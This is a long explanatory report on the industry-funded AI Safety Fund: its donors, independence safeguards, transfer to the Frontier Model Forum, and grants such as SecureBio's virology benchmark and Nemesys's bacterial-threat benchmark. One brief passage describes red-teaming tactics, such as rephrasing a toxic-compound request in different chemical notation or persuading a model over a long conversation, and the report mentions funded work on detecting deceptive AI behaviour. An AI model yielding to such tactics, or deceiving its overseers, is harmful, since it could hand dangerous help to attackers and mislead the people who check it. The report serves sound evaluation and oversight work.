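# The AI Safety Fund and Industry-Financed Grants for Independent AI Safety Research

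## Why AI companies pay outside researchers, and what independence means

The AI Safety Fund is a fund of just over $10 million that pays people outside the large AI companies to develop tests for the most capable AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it with several philanthropic donors on 25 October 2023. In a joint statement, published by OpenAI as *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), they promised the money to independent researchers at universities, research institutes and startups, mainly for new ways of finding dangerous capabilities in AI systems. The four companies therefore help pay for tests of their own products.

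The same four companies had founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as their industry body. The Forum's *Our mission* describes it as a nonprofit that does no lobbying, is funded by its members' fees and answers to a board of their representatives. The Forum focuses on severe risks to public safety, mainly from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Since 2025 it has also managed the fund, which an outside nonprofit previously ran.

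A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. To decide membership, the Forum uses a more exact rule, under which a model counts if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. The threshold rises over time, so last year's frontier model may now be well below it.

### Why developers' own tests are not enough

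Developers test their own models before release and know them better than anyone else does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for wanting outsiders as well. First, a company's staff cannot foresee every way a system might do harm, and close-knit teams tend to dismiss their own doubts. Second, the company wants to release the product, and its safety team may come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early.

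Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which developers fixed safety problems found in pre-release tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also credits the two bodies with "concrete improvements in our systems". Neither body depends on grants from the companies, so the example supports outside testing in general more than testing that companies fund.

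The companies accept the case for outside assessment in principle. The Frontier Model Forum's technical report *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists three uses for such assessments: confirming a developer's own results, checking its safety claims by different methods, and supplying expertise it lacks. These uses require different degrees of independence. A company that hires a biosecurity specialist to design a test for its internal team is paying for expertise, while one that lets outsiders choose their own methods risks unfavorable results.

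### The kinds of test

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. One project listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, for instance, assesses whether AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) can perform tasks that could enable large-scale harm. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* distinguishes tests of a model's maximum capability, which testers run before the developer adds safeguards, from tests of whether the safeguards hold. Anyone with an account can try to defeat a released product's safeguards, but measuring maximum capability usually requires a version of the model that only the developer can provide.

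A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. It might consist of several hundred questions on laboratory procedure, identical for every model and marked automatically. A high score is easy to misread. The Forum's report on outside assessments warns that a test of pathogen knowledge may measure general microbiology but not the ability to make a weapon.

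Red teaming means probing a system for harmful capabilities or outputs. For example, a tester might ask how to make a toxic compound and, if the system refuses, ask again using a different chemical notation or try to gradually persuade it over a long conversation.

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. In the Forum's example, one group has a frontier model, the other has only web search, and both attempt steps of a protocol for synthesising a pathogen. The difference between the groups' results indicates how much risk the model adds beyond what people could already do.

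Publishing this kind of work can be dangerous, so some funders and laboratories use an information-hazard review, which checks before publication whether a finding could help someone cause harm. For example, a team that finds a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards might report how often it worked but withhold the prompt. How much to disclose is unsettled. UK AISI describes a tension between being open about methods and preventing others from reproducing a dangerous capability.

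### The White House promise

The founders presented the fund as a way of keeping a public promise. On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including the Forum's four founders. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), the full text, lists eight commitments, which applied to models more powerful than any then released. Three concern outside scrutiny. The companies promised to conduct internal and external red teaming, with help from independent experts, and to support research to improve such testing. They also promised to encourage third parties to find and report weaknesses, and to publish their safety evaluations as far as they could do so responsibly.

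In the October announcement, the founders called the fund "an important part of fulfilling" the pledge on third-party discovery, but it only loosely fits that pledge. The companies had promised to offer bounties, contests or prizes, or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs. A bounty rewards someone who has already found a flaw and who chose where to look, while a grant is paid in advance to a person the funder has picked, for a project the funder has approved. The fund more closely matches the promise of research on red teaming.

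It would be hard to say that the companies broke their commitments, because nobody had written down what compliance required. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story from the same day, noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

### Five points at which a donor can shape research

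*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) calls an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and can report their findings, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their infrastructure. The paper also requires that evaluators can run and repeat the tests and keep working over time. Losing access to the model can stop a researcher's work even if she is free to publish her findings.

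A donor can affect all this at five points, starting with the choice of topics. The fund's founders asked for tests of dangerous capabilities, and according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money is reserved for narrow projects on "urgent bottlenecks". Applicants can infer from this which topics are likely to be funded. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares technology companies with the tobacco industry, argues that scientists who need grants will change their questions once they know what a funder will not pay for. This is plausible, but it is inferred from incentives rather than from a count of scientists who did so.

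A company's choice of grantees can influence a field even when no researcher changes their methods or views. Scientists already differ in both, and a company can fund the ones whose work tends to suit it without interfering in that work. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection". In heart medicine, drug companies supported researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective, and many of those researchers became prominent with that funding. Grants by invitation leave more room for this than an open call does, since outsiders never learn who else might have applied. The AI Safety Fund began with invitations, reserving its initial grants for "solicited grantees", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*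 (April 2024).

AI companies can control researchers' access to what they study in a way most industrial donors cannot, because the models are usually on the companies' own servers. According to Brundage and colleagues, outsiders normally get access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The Forum's report on outside assessments recommends that assessors receive only the minimum information necessary, which protects trade secrets and reduces the risk of theft but leaves the developer to judge what is necessary. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the two sides agree on access rights before a review begins, so that the developer cannot cut them back after a worrying result.

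Adan and colleagues score a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource for the period it covers, because the giver cannot withdraw it at will. They score free usage credits from a provider as only partly the evaluator's own.

Advice on a study's design can both improve the study and steer it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that the company gives outside evaluators guidance on drawing out a model's best performance, asks them to run at least a baseline through its own coding tool, Codex, and supplies records of the model's reasoning where a test needs them. Much of this advice is good, because a poor set-up makes a model look weaker, and so safer, than it is, and the company is pushing evaluators towards the less flattering result. Evaluators still have to be free to ignore the advice.

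Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss a case from social media that shows more clearly how far a design choice can decide a result. In a study of benefits to users' well-being, researchers at Meta accepted findings with a p-value below 0.1 (the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect). A later collaboration between Meta and academics, on the 2020 US election, used a stricter threshold and corrected for the number of outcomes it tested. It found a 2.6 per cent fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it, and declared the effect not significant. Under the looser threshold, the corrected value would have counted as a finding. Correcting for many outcomes is standard good practice, so the difference could have arisen without anyone acting in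 bad faith.

Funders can also compromise independence by controlling publication. Brundage and colleagues observe that outside readers often cannot tell whether someone has softened or withheld a negative finding. A funder has a legitimate reason to review papers on dangerous capabilities before publication, but an information-hazard review can delay an embarrassing result as easily as a hazardous one. The researcher's independence therefore depends heavily on who conducts the review and whether the researcher can contest it.

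### Effects on the agenda and effects on results

A donor can affect a study's results, meaning what it finds or concludes, and the research agenda, meaning which questions researchers study. The agenda can be badly skewed even when every result is correct.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount that Coca-Cola has funded extensive research on the link between a sedentary life and obesity. If that funding produced forty sound papers on exercise while only a handful of papers dealt with sugary drinks, an official who read the literature carefully would end up focusing on exercise. Tobacco companies similarly promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer, which it is, but the studies still drew attention away from cigarettes.

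The usual safeguards of science do little to detect selective funding. Peer review and replication test the results of completed studies, so they cannot reveal which studies were never done. Disclosures in individual papers do not reveal the pattern either, because detecting it requires comparing what a funder supported with what it could have supported. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) points out that selective support for certain scientists can skew the record even without misconduct.

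The same question arises for the AI Safety Fund. Brundage and colleagues list social harms, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm, among the risks that auditors should cover. These harms lie outside the Forum's main focus on weapons and cyberattacks. Leaving them to other funders may be sensible, given how severe the weapons risks are. A small fund with a narrow remit does little to distort research priorities if governments and foundations pay for the rest, but the distortion grows if companies come to provide a large share of the field's funding.

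### The case for company involvement and the case against

Opinions on industry money differ partly by discipline. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites a review that found that research on policy tends to favour ties between universities and industry, while philosophers of science more often condemn them.

The companies' case rests on knowledge and access. Their staff see what a new model can do before outsiders do, so they have a better idea of which questions are urgent. When the fund moved to the Forum, the AI Safety Fund website praised the Forum's closeness to developers and its ability to "align research investments with emerging AI safety priorities". On this view, a funder without such contacts could easily fund tests that are out of date before they are finished. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study with experts in AI safety and ethics, also stresses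 the value of industry's research talent and its data on how people use AI. Bak-Coleman and colleagues severely criticize industry influence but do not want a complete wall between companies and universities, because collaboration can give academics data they would otherwise never get.

Critics argue that a researcher whose next project needs the same company's money or models has a reason to avoid questions that would embarrass it. Adan and colleagues describe this as an implicit pressure that works without threats or censorship. An expert in *Studying People to Study AI*, a policy manager at a nonprofit, said that companies have business incentives to make their models appear extremely robust. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) add that many assessors are small organisations, which makes them more vulnerable. They cite Arthur Andersen,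 the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. The comparison only partly fits research grants. Andersen had to judge one client's accounts, whereas a grantee who builds a benchmark may judge no particular company, so the temptation to avoid embarrassing the funder comes earlier, when the grantee decides what to measure.

Few of these critics want the companies to stop paying. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends requiring companies to fund evaluations but giving them no say in who carries them out. Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund pooled from several donors that would select and pay the assessors, and they suggest that the Forum could start it by expanding the AI Safety Fund. Pooling makes researchers less dependent on any single company, but it does much less to counter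 the influence of interests that all the companies share, and each developer could still grant or refuse access.

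## How the fund was set up, and its transfer to the Forum in 2025

The four companies launched the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with philanthropic donations from Eric Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The donors' money was separate from the companies' money, but all four donors had ties to the technology industry. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was an early investor in Anthropic. The Packard Foundation grew out of a computer hardware fortune, and the McGovern Foundation out of a technology publishing fortune.

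OpenAI and the Forum posted different versions of the launch text. In its version, OpenAI noted in a footnote that the Packard Foundation intended to contribute but had not formally committed any money at the time, and also wrote that the companies expected additional contributions from other partners. The Forum's version, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, omits the footnote and the statement about other partners. Its readers would have taken the whole "over $10 million" as committed, when part of it was still an intention.

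Packard probably paid. In April 2024 the Frontier Model Forum listed the foundation among the funders without qualification, and in December 2025 it described the support from Packard and the others in the past tense. There is no sign that the additional partners contributed. The Forum still puts the fund at "$10 million+" and lists the same eight donors, except that Schmidt Sciences, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, has replaced Schmidt himself.

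### Tracing the money

The launch texts and the Forum's later notices do not list how much each donor gave. But American nonprofits have to report their larger grants to the tax authority, and databases built on those reports show two of the contributions.

OpenAI's nonprofit parent gave $1 million to Meridian Prime, the charity that held the fund's money, with "AI Safety Fund" as the stated purpose. It seems to have paid in 2024, at least two months after the public promise. Kindora, a grants database, dates the grant to 2025, but that is probably the year of the filing, because the 22 grants it lists for 2025 add up to $7,610,333, exactly the total for calendar year 2024 in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. The grant was the nonprofit's largest of 2024, according to AllMind AI's news summary *OpenAI Nonprofit Gave $7.5 Million in 2024 Before Restructuring*.

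Schmidt's contribution was also $1 million. Cause IQ's *Meridian Prime*, a profile of the charity, lists it as a grant from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, labeled "Ai Safety Fund With the Frontier Model Forum". Cause IQ lists another $1 million from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, but that grant was for general support, and Founders Pledge is not among the fund's named donors.

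These two grants make up less than a fifth of the fund. If OpenAI and Schmidt gave nothing else, the other six donors gave more than $8 million in total, so at least one of them gave well over $1 million. OpenAI may have given more from its business accounts, and those payments would not appear among a nonprofit's grants.

Because of this gap, it is unclear how much of the fund is company money. The published figures are consistent with each of the four companies having given either $1 million or $2 million. If each gave $1 million, philanthropists supplied most of the total, and it would be misleading to think of the fund as mainly an industry programme, but if each gave $2 million, the companies supplied most of it.

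Meridian Prime has been a tax-exempt charity since May 2022, according to Holdings' *Meridian Prime Inc*. For fiscal year 2023 it filed the short electronic postcard that the tax authority accepts from organisations with receipts of about $50,000 or less, according to Cause IQ. Impala, another nonprofit database, lists revenue of $13.1 million for the 2024 filing year and an operating budget of around $1.9 million. Holdings puts the charity's assets at $13.2 million.

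The jump is consistent with the arrival of the fund's money, and the small budget suggests that most of that money had not yet reached researchers. But the $13.1 million cannot be treated as the fund's total, because Impala also lists the Rockefeller Foundation and the New Tamarind Foundation as recent funders of Meridian Prime and reports that no single funder supplied half or more of its revenue.

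### The original safeguards

The companies chose the Meridian Institute to distribute the money. Meridian is a nonprofit consultancy that had worked since 1997 on climate, food systems, disaster risk and public health, mostly by bringing opposing parties together and managing projects for others. It had run pooled funds before, including the Lacuna Fund, which pays for machine-learning datasets. A Meridian entity called Meridian Prime administered the AI Safety Fund, and the Forum uses the names Meridian Institute and Meridian Prime almost interchangeably in its notices.

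An administrator of this kind separates the donors from the researchers. The donors pay into a single account, and somebody who does not work for them runs the calls for proposals and signs the grant agreements. If a researcher's work displeases one of the companies, a separate organisation still decides on her next instalment. The arrangement works best if the administrator does not depend on the donors for its income. The evidence on this is mixed, because Meridian Prime had almost no income before the fund arrived, while the Meridian Institute took in $38.1 million in tax year 2023, according to Kindora's *MERIDIAN INSTITUTE*, and most of that was unrelated to AI.

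An advisory committee was to support Meridian's work. In the launch announcement, the companies described its members as independent outside experts, experts from AI companies, and people with grantmaking experience. They did not say how many seats each group would have, whether the committee would vote or only advise, or whether a company's expert would have to recuse themselves from proposals concerning that company's model. The launch texts, the Forum's April 2024 notice and the later calls for proposals do not name the members. The April notice mentions only a minor task for the committee, guiding further opportunities to share the funded work.

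It is unclear how many advisory bodies there were. The companies announced a separate advisory board to guide the Forum's strategy and priorities. Meridian's launch note, copied in the grants directory Granted AI, contains nearly the same sentence but assigns the board to the AI Safety Fund. There may also have been a panel of technical reviewers. Two of the calls that Meridian Prime issued in November 2024 carry a leftover page header from another document, dated May 2024, whose truncated title begins "Draft AISF Terms of Reference" and seems to refer to a technical review. Someone at Meridian was evidently drafting rules for reviewers, which the public notices do not mention.

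The fund's independence is stated most plainly in those calls. Meridian Prime's *RFP* (2024) for cybersecurity research describes the fund as "independent of its funders" and says that critical views of the funders will not rule out a grant. Meridian Prime repeated this assurance in its biosecurity call and in a December call on AI agents. The assurance is useful to an applicant who has criticised OpenAI in public, but it covers only one of the ways a donor can influence research. A critic could win a grant only for a project on a topic the fund had decided to support, and the companies had experts on the committee that advised the fund.

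Applicants also had to meet the fund's conflict-of-interest policy and confirm that they could sign its template grant agreement. Meridian posted both documents on the fund's website and linked to them from the calls. Neither is on the Forum's current page for the fund, and their missing terms are the largest gap in the public account of how it worked. The policy evidently applied to applicants, but it is unclear from the calls whether it also bound committee members from the companies. The grant agreement matters more, because a contract of this type normally settles whether the funder sees a paper before publication, how long it has to comment and whether it can block publication, all of which could let a funder influence results directly.

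In the fund's calls, Meridian Prime preferred open-source licences and asked applicants to justify any limits on access, which it would accept if open release could cause harm or compromise privacy. Applicants also had to supply their own plan for handling security-sensitive findings. Researchers therefore made the initial judgment about what was too dangerous to publish, but it is unclear from the calls who made the final decision.

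### Meridian's closure

In a notice dated 12 May 2025, the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it would wind down. It blamed a shrinking pipeline of work, policy changes that had hurt American nonprofits, and its already weak finances. According to Kindora's figures, Meridian had spent about $600,000 more than it took in during tax year 2023. Its board chair, Kevin Cavanaugh, wrote that the organisation was "out of runway". The institute planned to lay off most of its staff, put its general counsel in charge, and finish winding down by the end of September.

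The fund lost its administrator because Meridian, a consultancy that depended on other work, ran short of money. The notice does not mention AI or the AI Safety Fund, and nothing in it suggests that the companies wanted Meridian removed or that anyone was unhappy with how it handled the grants.

The Forum says, both on its current page and in its December 2025 notice, that Meridian announced its closure in June 2025. Meridian itself dates the announcement to May, as does the Lacuna Fund, which lost its secretariat in the same closure. June may be when the Forum learned of the closure or took over the fund, but giving it as the date of the announcement appears to be a mistake.

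The transfer came while applicants to the last of the three calls, which had closed on 31 January 2025, were waiting for decisions. They learned from a transition notice, preserved in a copy of the AI Safety Fund's old website, that the Frontier Model Forum would take over management and announce the outcome of the recent grant cycle. The Forum named 11 grantees on 11 December.

### The fund under the Forum

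While Meridian ran the fund, the Frontier Model Forum described it on its website as "administered independently by Meridian Prime". On the current page, the Forum says it manages the fund directly. The page still uses the phrase "independent research", but this now refers only to the grantees, whereas it used to include the grantmaker.

The present page also lacks the earlier page's form for researchers interested in future rounds and its link to the fund's separate website. Neither page mentions the advisory committee, so its absence from the present one is only weak evidence that the Forum dissolved it. Meridian Prime promised in its calls not to penalise critics. The Forum has not repeated that promise, but this is also weak evidence that it dropped it, because the Forum has issued no call of its own for the fund. The outside administrator is gone, and whether any of the other original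 safeguards survive is not publicly known.

According to its first tax return, republished by Siviq, the Forum took in $2 million from July 2023 to June 2024, practically all of it membership dues. It received no donations and paid no grants. This confirms that the fund's money was off the Forum's books in the Meridian period, as the website indicated.

Each voting member may appoint one director to the Forum's board. The directors at the end of that year included Anna Makanju of OpenAI, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Nicklas Lundblad of Google DeepMind. On the form, the Forum counted four of its five voting directors as independent. For tax purposes, this means roughly that a director draws no pay from the organisation and has no private dealings with it, so someone who works full time for a member company can qualify.

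The Forum has its own conflict-of-interest policy. Directors sign a statement every year, and some of them disclose financial interests and family ties. Such a policy would catch a director who owned part of a company applying for a grant. It is less suited to a conflict shared by all the member companies, as would happen if they all preferred that nobody build a certain test. The return also records that the Forum had no whistleblower policy and no independently audited accounts, which is unremarkable for an organisation in its first year with one employee on the payroll. The Forum may have added both since.

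Meridian Prime is a public charity, to which donors can make tax-deductible gifts, but the Forum answered "no" on its tax return when asked whether it was a charity of that type. American charities may pass money to other kinds of organisation only for charitable purposes, so the remaining money should still be tied to research. None of the notices about the transfer includes its terms or makes clear whether the balance moved into the Forum's accounts or is with another holder that pays out on the Forum's instructions.

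### How much the transfer changed

On a charitable view, the transfer changed little. The companies had influence on the agenda from the start, through their experts' places on the advisory committee. Meridian wrote in its launch note that it would work "in partnership" with the Forum and draw on the expertise of the Forum's members. The Forum's earlier page described the fund's mission as aligned with the Forum's own mandate. The label on Schmidt's grant suggests that one of the philanthropic donors saw the fund as a joint project with the Forum. Meridian was a generalist that needed outside expertise on AI, which the Forum has in-house. Somebody also had to take over quickly, because applications were pending and the administrator was about to close.

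Critics of industry funding would answer that all this describes influence on topics, whereas the administrator's independence mattered most in choosing between proposals. Under Meridian, a company expert who disliked a project had to persuade people who did not work for the companies. The Forum's staff, who now manage the money, work for an organisation that is funded by the companies' dues and answers to directors the companies appoint. Such staff can notice which grants would be unwelcome without being given an order. Moving the fund to another neutral nonprofit was also an ordinary option, since Meridian had promised in its closure notice to find new sponsors for the organisations whose money it managed. The transition notice gives reasons for choosing the Forum, chiefly its closeness to developers, but does not explain why closeness should outweigh separation in a fund for independent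 research.

The critics are right that a real, though imperfect, separation between donors and grantmaker ended in 2025. There is no public evidence on whether any grant has gone to a different researcher as a result.

The most useful missing fact is who picked the 11 grantees. If Meridian's reviewers had ranked the proposals before the institute closed, the Forum mostly carried out their decisions, and the second round was in effect part of the old arrangement. If the Forum's staff chose the grantees, the companies' industry body selected projects worth more than $5 million. The Forum's December announcement credited "a rigorous review process" without naming the reviewers, and the transition notice is consistent with either possibility. The Forum could easily say who made the selection and, if they still apply, republish the conflict-of-interest policy and the grant agreement.

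### The remaining money

The Forum has not published how much money is left for the narrow projects it now plans to fund. The second round used more than $5 million of the fund's original total of just over $10 million. The first round and Meridian's costs must also come out of that total, so probably well under half of it remains.

The Forum has also not explained how it will choose the projects. A narrow project on an urgent problem may need a specialist the Forum already knows, and inviting that person would be faster than holding an open competition. Inviting specialists would also return the fund to the solicited grants it began with, but without an outside administrator.

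As of August 2026, the newest item on the Forum's page for the fund was the December 2025 announcement, and the page listed no grants from the remaining money. Tax filings may show more. The Forum signed its first return about seven and a half months after the financial year ended. On the same schedule, its return for July 2025 to June 2026, the first full year of direct management, would be ready in early 2027 and should list any grants the Forum paid from its own accounts.

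## The two grant rounds: what was asked for and who was paid

The AI Safety Fund has given out most of its money in two rounds of grants. The first, in 2024, paid $4 million to 12 recipients the fund had invited. The second, in 2025, paid a little over $5.2 million to 11 applicants who answered open calls. Both figures come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

The two rounds total at least $9.2 million. The Forum's annual report calls the fund a $12 million initiative, but its web page for the fund still lists "$10 million+". The Forum does not explain the difference, which might be interest or a late gift. If the fund held $12 million, at most $2.8 million is left for the narrow projects the Forum now plans, or nearer $1 million if it held only a little over $10 million. Meridian's costs reduce either amount.

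### Twelve invited recipients

The Frontier Model Forum announced the first round on its website on 1 April 2024. In the notice, Meridian Prime wrote that the money would go to solicited researchers working on new evaluations, red teaming and benchmarks. The round would fund only research on deployed models, so grantees did not have to negotiate special access but had little prospect of measuring a model's maximum capability.

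Meridian Prime promised to publish the recipients' names in July on the fund's website. The Frontier Model Forum described the round as complete in a progress update at the end of August, but did not name the recipients. Its page for the fund dates an update on the grantmaking to November 2024, so the names seem to have come out about four months late, in the same month the next competition opened.

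The Forum does not repeat the full list on that page or in its annual report. It names two of the 12, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, and lists the round's themes as biosafety evaluations, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways of identifying deceptive behaviour in AI systems. The average grant was about $333,000.

Publishing the names four months late is a small failing. Leaving ten of them off the Forum's own pages is more serious, because nobody could apply to this round and the list of recipients is the best evidence outsiders have of how the fund chose. Without it they cannot check, for example, how many of the 12 recipients already worked for the companies that paid for the grants.

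### SecureBio's virology benchmark

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, used its grant to build the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* in June 2025. Its 322 questions cover the advice a researcher needs when an experiment with viruses has gone wrong, whereas many biology benchmarks test textbook knowledge. The questions come with original photographs and microscope images, and experts validated them. The Forum says the dataset is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

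The virology test is the fund's best-known product, and the only one the Forum's executive director names in his letter introducing the annual report. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), a review of the organisation's year by two of its directors, reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's benchmarks and evaluations. The citations are in model cards, which developers publish with new models, or in the companies' risk management frameworks. The test also came up repeatedly at a congressional hearing on biosecurity and AI. SecureBio has an interest in making its work look influential, but anyone can check its claims about public documents, and there is little reason to doubt them.

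However, the list of five companies covers everything SecureBio has built, including several private benchmarks, so it does not establish that all five use the virology test.

A citation also does not show that a company has changed what it does. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published risk frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest was 34 per cent. They found the commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. A developer can therefore name a benchmark in its framework without committing to act on any particular score.

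Even a firm commitment would not settle what a score means. Mueller and Donoughe concede that nobody yet knows how benchmark results translate into real danger, and they make this question a priority for 2026. The Forum has helped pay for a laboratory trial of AI help for novices that bears on this question.

Benchmarks also become less informative over time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) applied item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The paper concluded that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer carry information. A set of harder tasks still separates the models, and recent progress has been concentrated on those tasks. Both of the fund's biology benchmarks were finished in early 2025, so they may have lost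 some of their value in this way.

SecureBio's position has changed since its first grant. According to Mueller and Donoughe, it now licenses evaluations to several frontier developers, tests models for them before release, and has supplied them with training data and lists of dangerous topics, which they used to filter what their models learn. A modest grant may have helped create a tool that developers found worth using, which was the fund's purpose. But the fund's most prominent grantee now earns money from companies whose models it tests, which gives some reason to question its independence. SecureBio also has a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and contracts with American and European government bodies, among other income, so it is less dependent on the companies than a small assessor with one client would be.

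### The bacterial benchmark

Nemesys Insights, an American company, used its first grant to develop a benchmark for threats involving bacteria. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that the work was complete, with about 1,000 prompts, but that the dataset and papers would not be released until after an information-hazard review. On 9 December 2025 the team posted three papers, making at least part of the research public.

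The design starts from criticisms of earlier benchmarks, which *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) sets out at length. One is that an average score can hide a danger. A model can fail three quarters of the questions and still be unsafe if its correct answers add up to fairly complete instructions for one dangerous task. An average can also exaggerate risk when ten or twenty questions depend on the same ability, because a small improvement in that ability raises the score a lot.

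Ackerman and colleagues also argue that earlier tests concentrated on sophisticated threats, although people with little skill are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model's help. A small group of extremists would ask a model for quite different things than a government laboratory would. The researchers add that unskilled attackers would also need some knowledge outside biology, which a benchmark written only by biologists will miss.

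The scheme is a hierarchy with five levels: broad categories of activity, elements, tasks, queries and prompts, which are the exact words a tester types into the model. Ten biosecurity experts contributed to the scheme and validated it. Since every prompt belongs to a task and every task to a category, a tester can add up the results at whichever level is useful and see where a model would help an attacker most. Developers need this information to decide which safeguards to build first, and a single overall score cannot provide it.

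*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts from red-team exercises, existing benchmarks, and people who wrote them online. The team removed duplicates, checked quality, and dropped prompts that could not reveal uplift, such as questions that an ordinary web search easily answers. This left 1,010 prompts, about one in seven.

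The third paper, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), reports a pilot in which the benchmark's own developers gave the prompts to one frontier model and had people assess its answers. They judged the benchmark a workable way to assess a model's risk quickly and find where the risk comes from. The pilot is decent evidence that testers can carry out the procedure, but much weaker evidence that a high score means a dangerous model.

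As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody involved has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so they had to reason from past cases. They acknowledge that the benchmark covers only bacteria and leaves out models connected to automated laboratories or specialised biological software. They also say that benchmarks are not enough without red teaming.

The information-hazard review led the team to withhold details of four of the nine categories from the public version of the first paper. The team disclosed the omission and offered the full scheme on request to people with a record of work in AI safety. The withheld details concern how to carry out an attack, not any company's product, so they don't suggest that the review shielded a donor from embarrassment. The Forum's notices do not identify the reviewers.

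It is less clear who can obtain the 1,010 prompts. In its annual report, issued the same month as the papers, the Frontier Model Forum still called the dataset and the publications "forthcoming", repeating its wording from June. Not everyone who comes across the research will learn who paid for it, either. The first paper's title page, introduction and conclusion do not mention the AI Safety Fund, and neither do the abstracts of the other two. The Forum's notices link the papers to the Fund.

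The papers' abstracts don't mention any developer using the bacterial benchmark, but Amazon, a Forum member, has had Nemesys test one of its models. According to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Nemesys gave Nova Premier 120 biology prompts, and three experts scored each answer blind for accuracy, completeness and safety. The model refused 17 per cent of the prompts and partly deflected another 18 per cent. It answered the other 78 prompts directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that was necessary, but not sufficient, for crossing Amazon's critical threshold for biological threats.

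Amazon does not connect these prompts with the fund's benchmark in its account, and it is not one of the fund's donors. The case is still relevant to independence, because a firm that had received money from the companies' fund gave Amazon, a member of their industry body, an unwelcome finding, and the finding was published.

### The three calls of 2024

Meridian Prime held an open competition for the second round. It published calls on biosecurity and cybersecurity on 18 November 2024, with proposals due on 20 January 2025. A third call, on AI agents and synthetic content, followed on 16 December, with proposals due on 31 January. Applicants had nine weeks for the first two calls and under seven, including the holidays, for the third.

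The calls reached ordinary universities, though not always quickly. The University of California, Santa Cruz, sent the first two calls to its researchers on 4 December, nine days after the fund stopped taking questions (UCSC, 2024).

The biosecurity call covered six topics. For four of them, Meridian Prime asked for tests of whether models could help someone hide dangerous work from normal oversight, whether they could make specialised biological design software more dangerous, how far they could act as research assistants for misuse, and whether they contained knowledge of ways around the controls on pathogens. The other two were about making models safer. One was "unlearning", which means removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model so that no prompt can bring it back. The other was tamper resistance for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, including to try to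 remove their safeguards.

In the cybersecurity call, Meridian Prime asked for realistic tests of whether models can find and exploit new weaknesses in software, and for forecasts of how AI will change attack and defence. It also asked for work with psychologists on threats aimed at people, such as phishing, where an attacker tricks someone into giving away a password. Its instructions for uplift studies were the most demanding in any of the calls. Researchers were to recruit participants with representative backgrounds and skills, and to compare AI help with several alternatives, including internet access, ordinary software tools and expert coaching. This is a good standard, because a study that compares people who have a model with people who have nothing will nearly always find uplift, and a developer learns very little from that.

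The third call was more about control. Meridian Prime asked for ways to give AI agents verifiable identities, to track what agents do inside an organisation and detect tampering with them, and to study unexpected behaviour as agents become more complex. It also asked for "scalable oversight", meaning methods that let people supervise systems too fast or too complicated to check step by step. Finally, it asked for tests of watermarks and similar markers that identify material made by AI.

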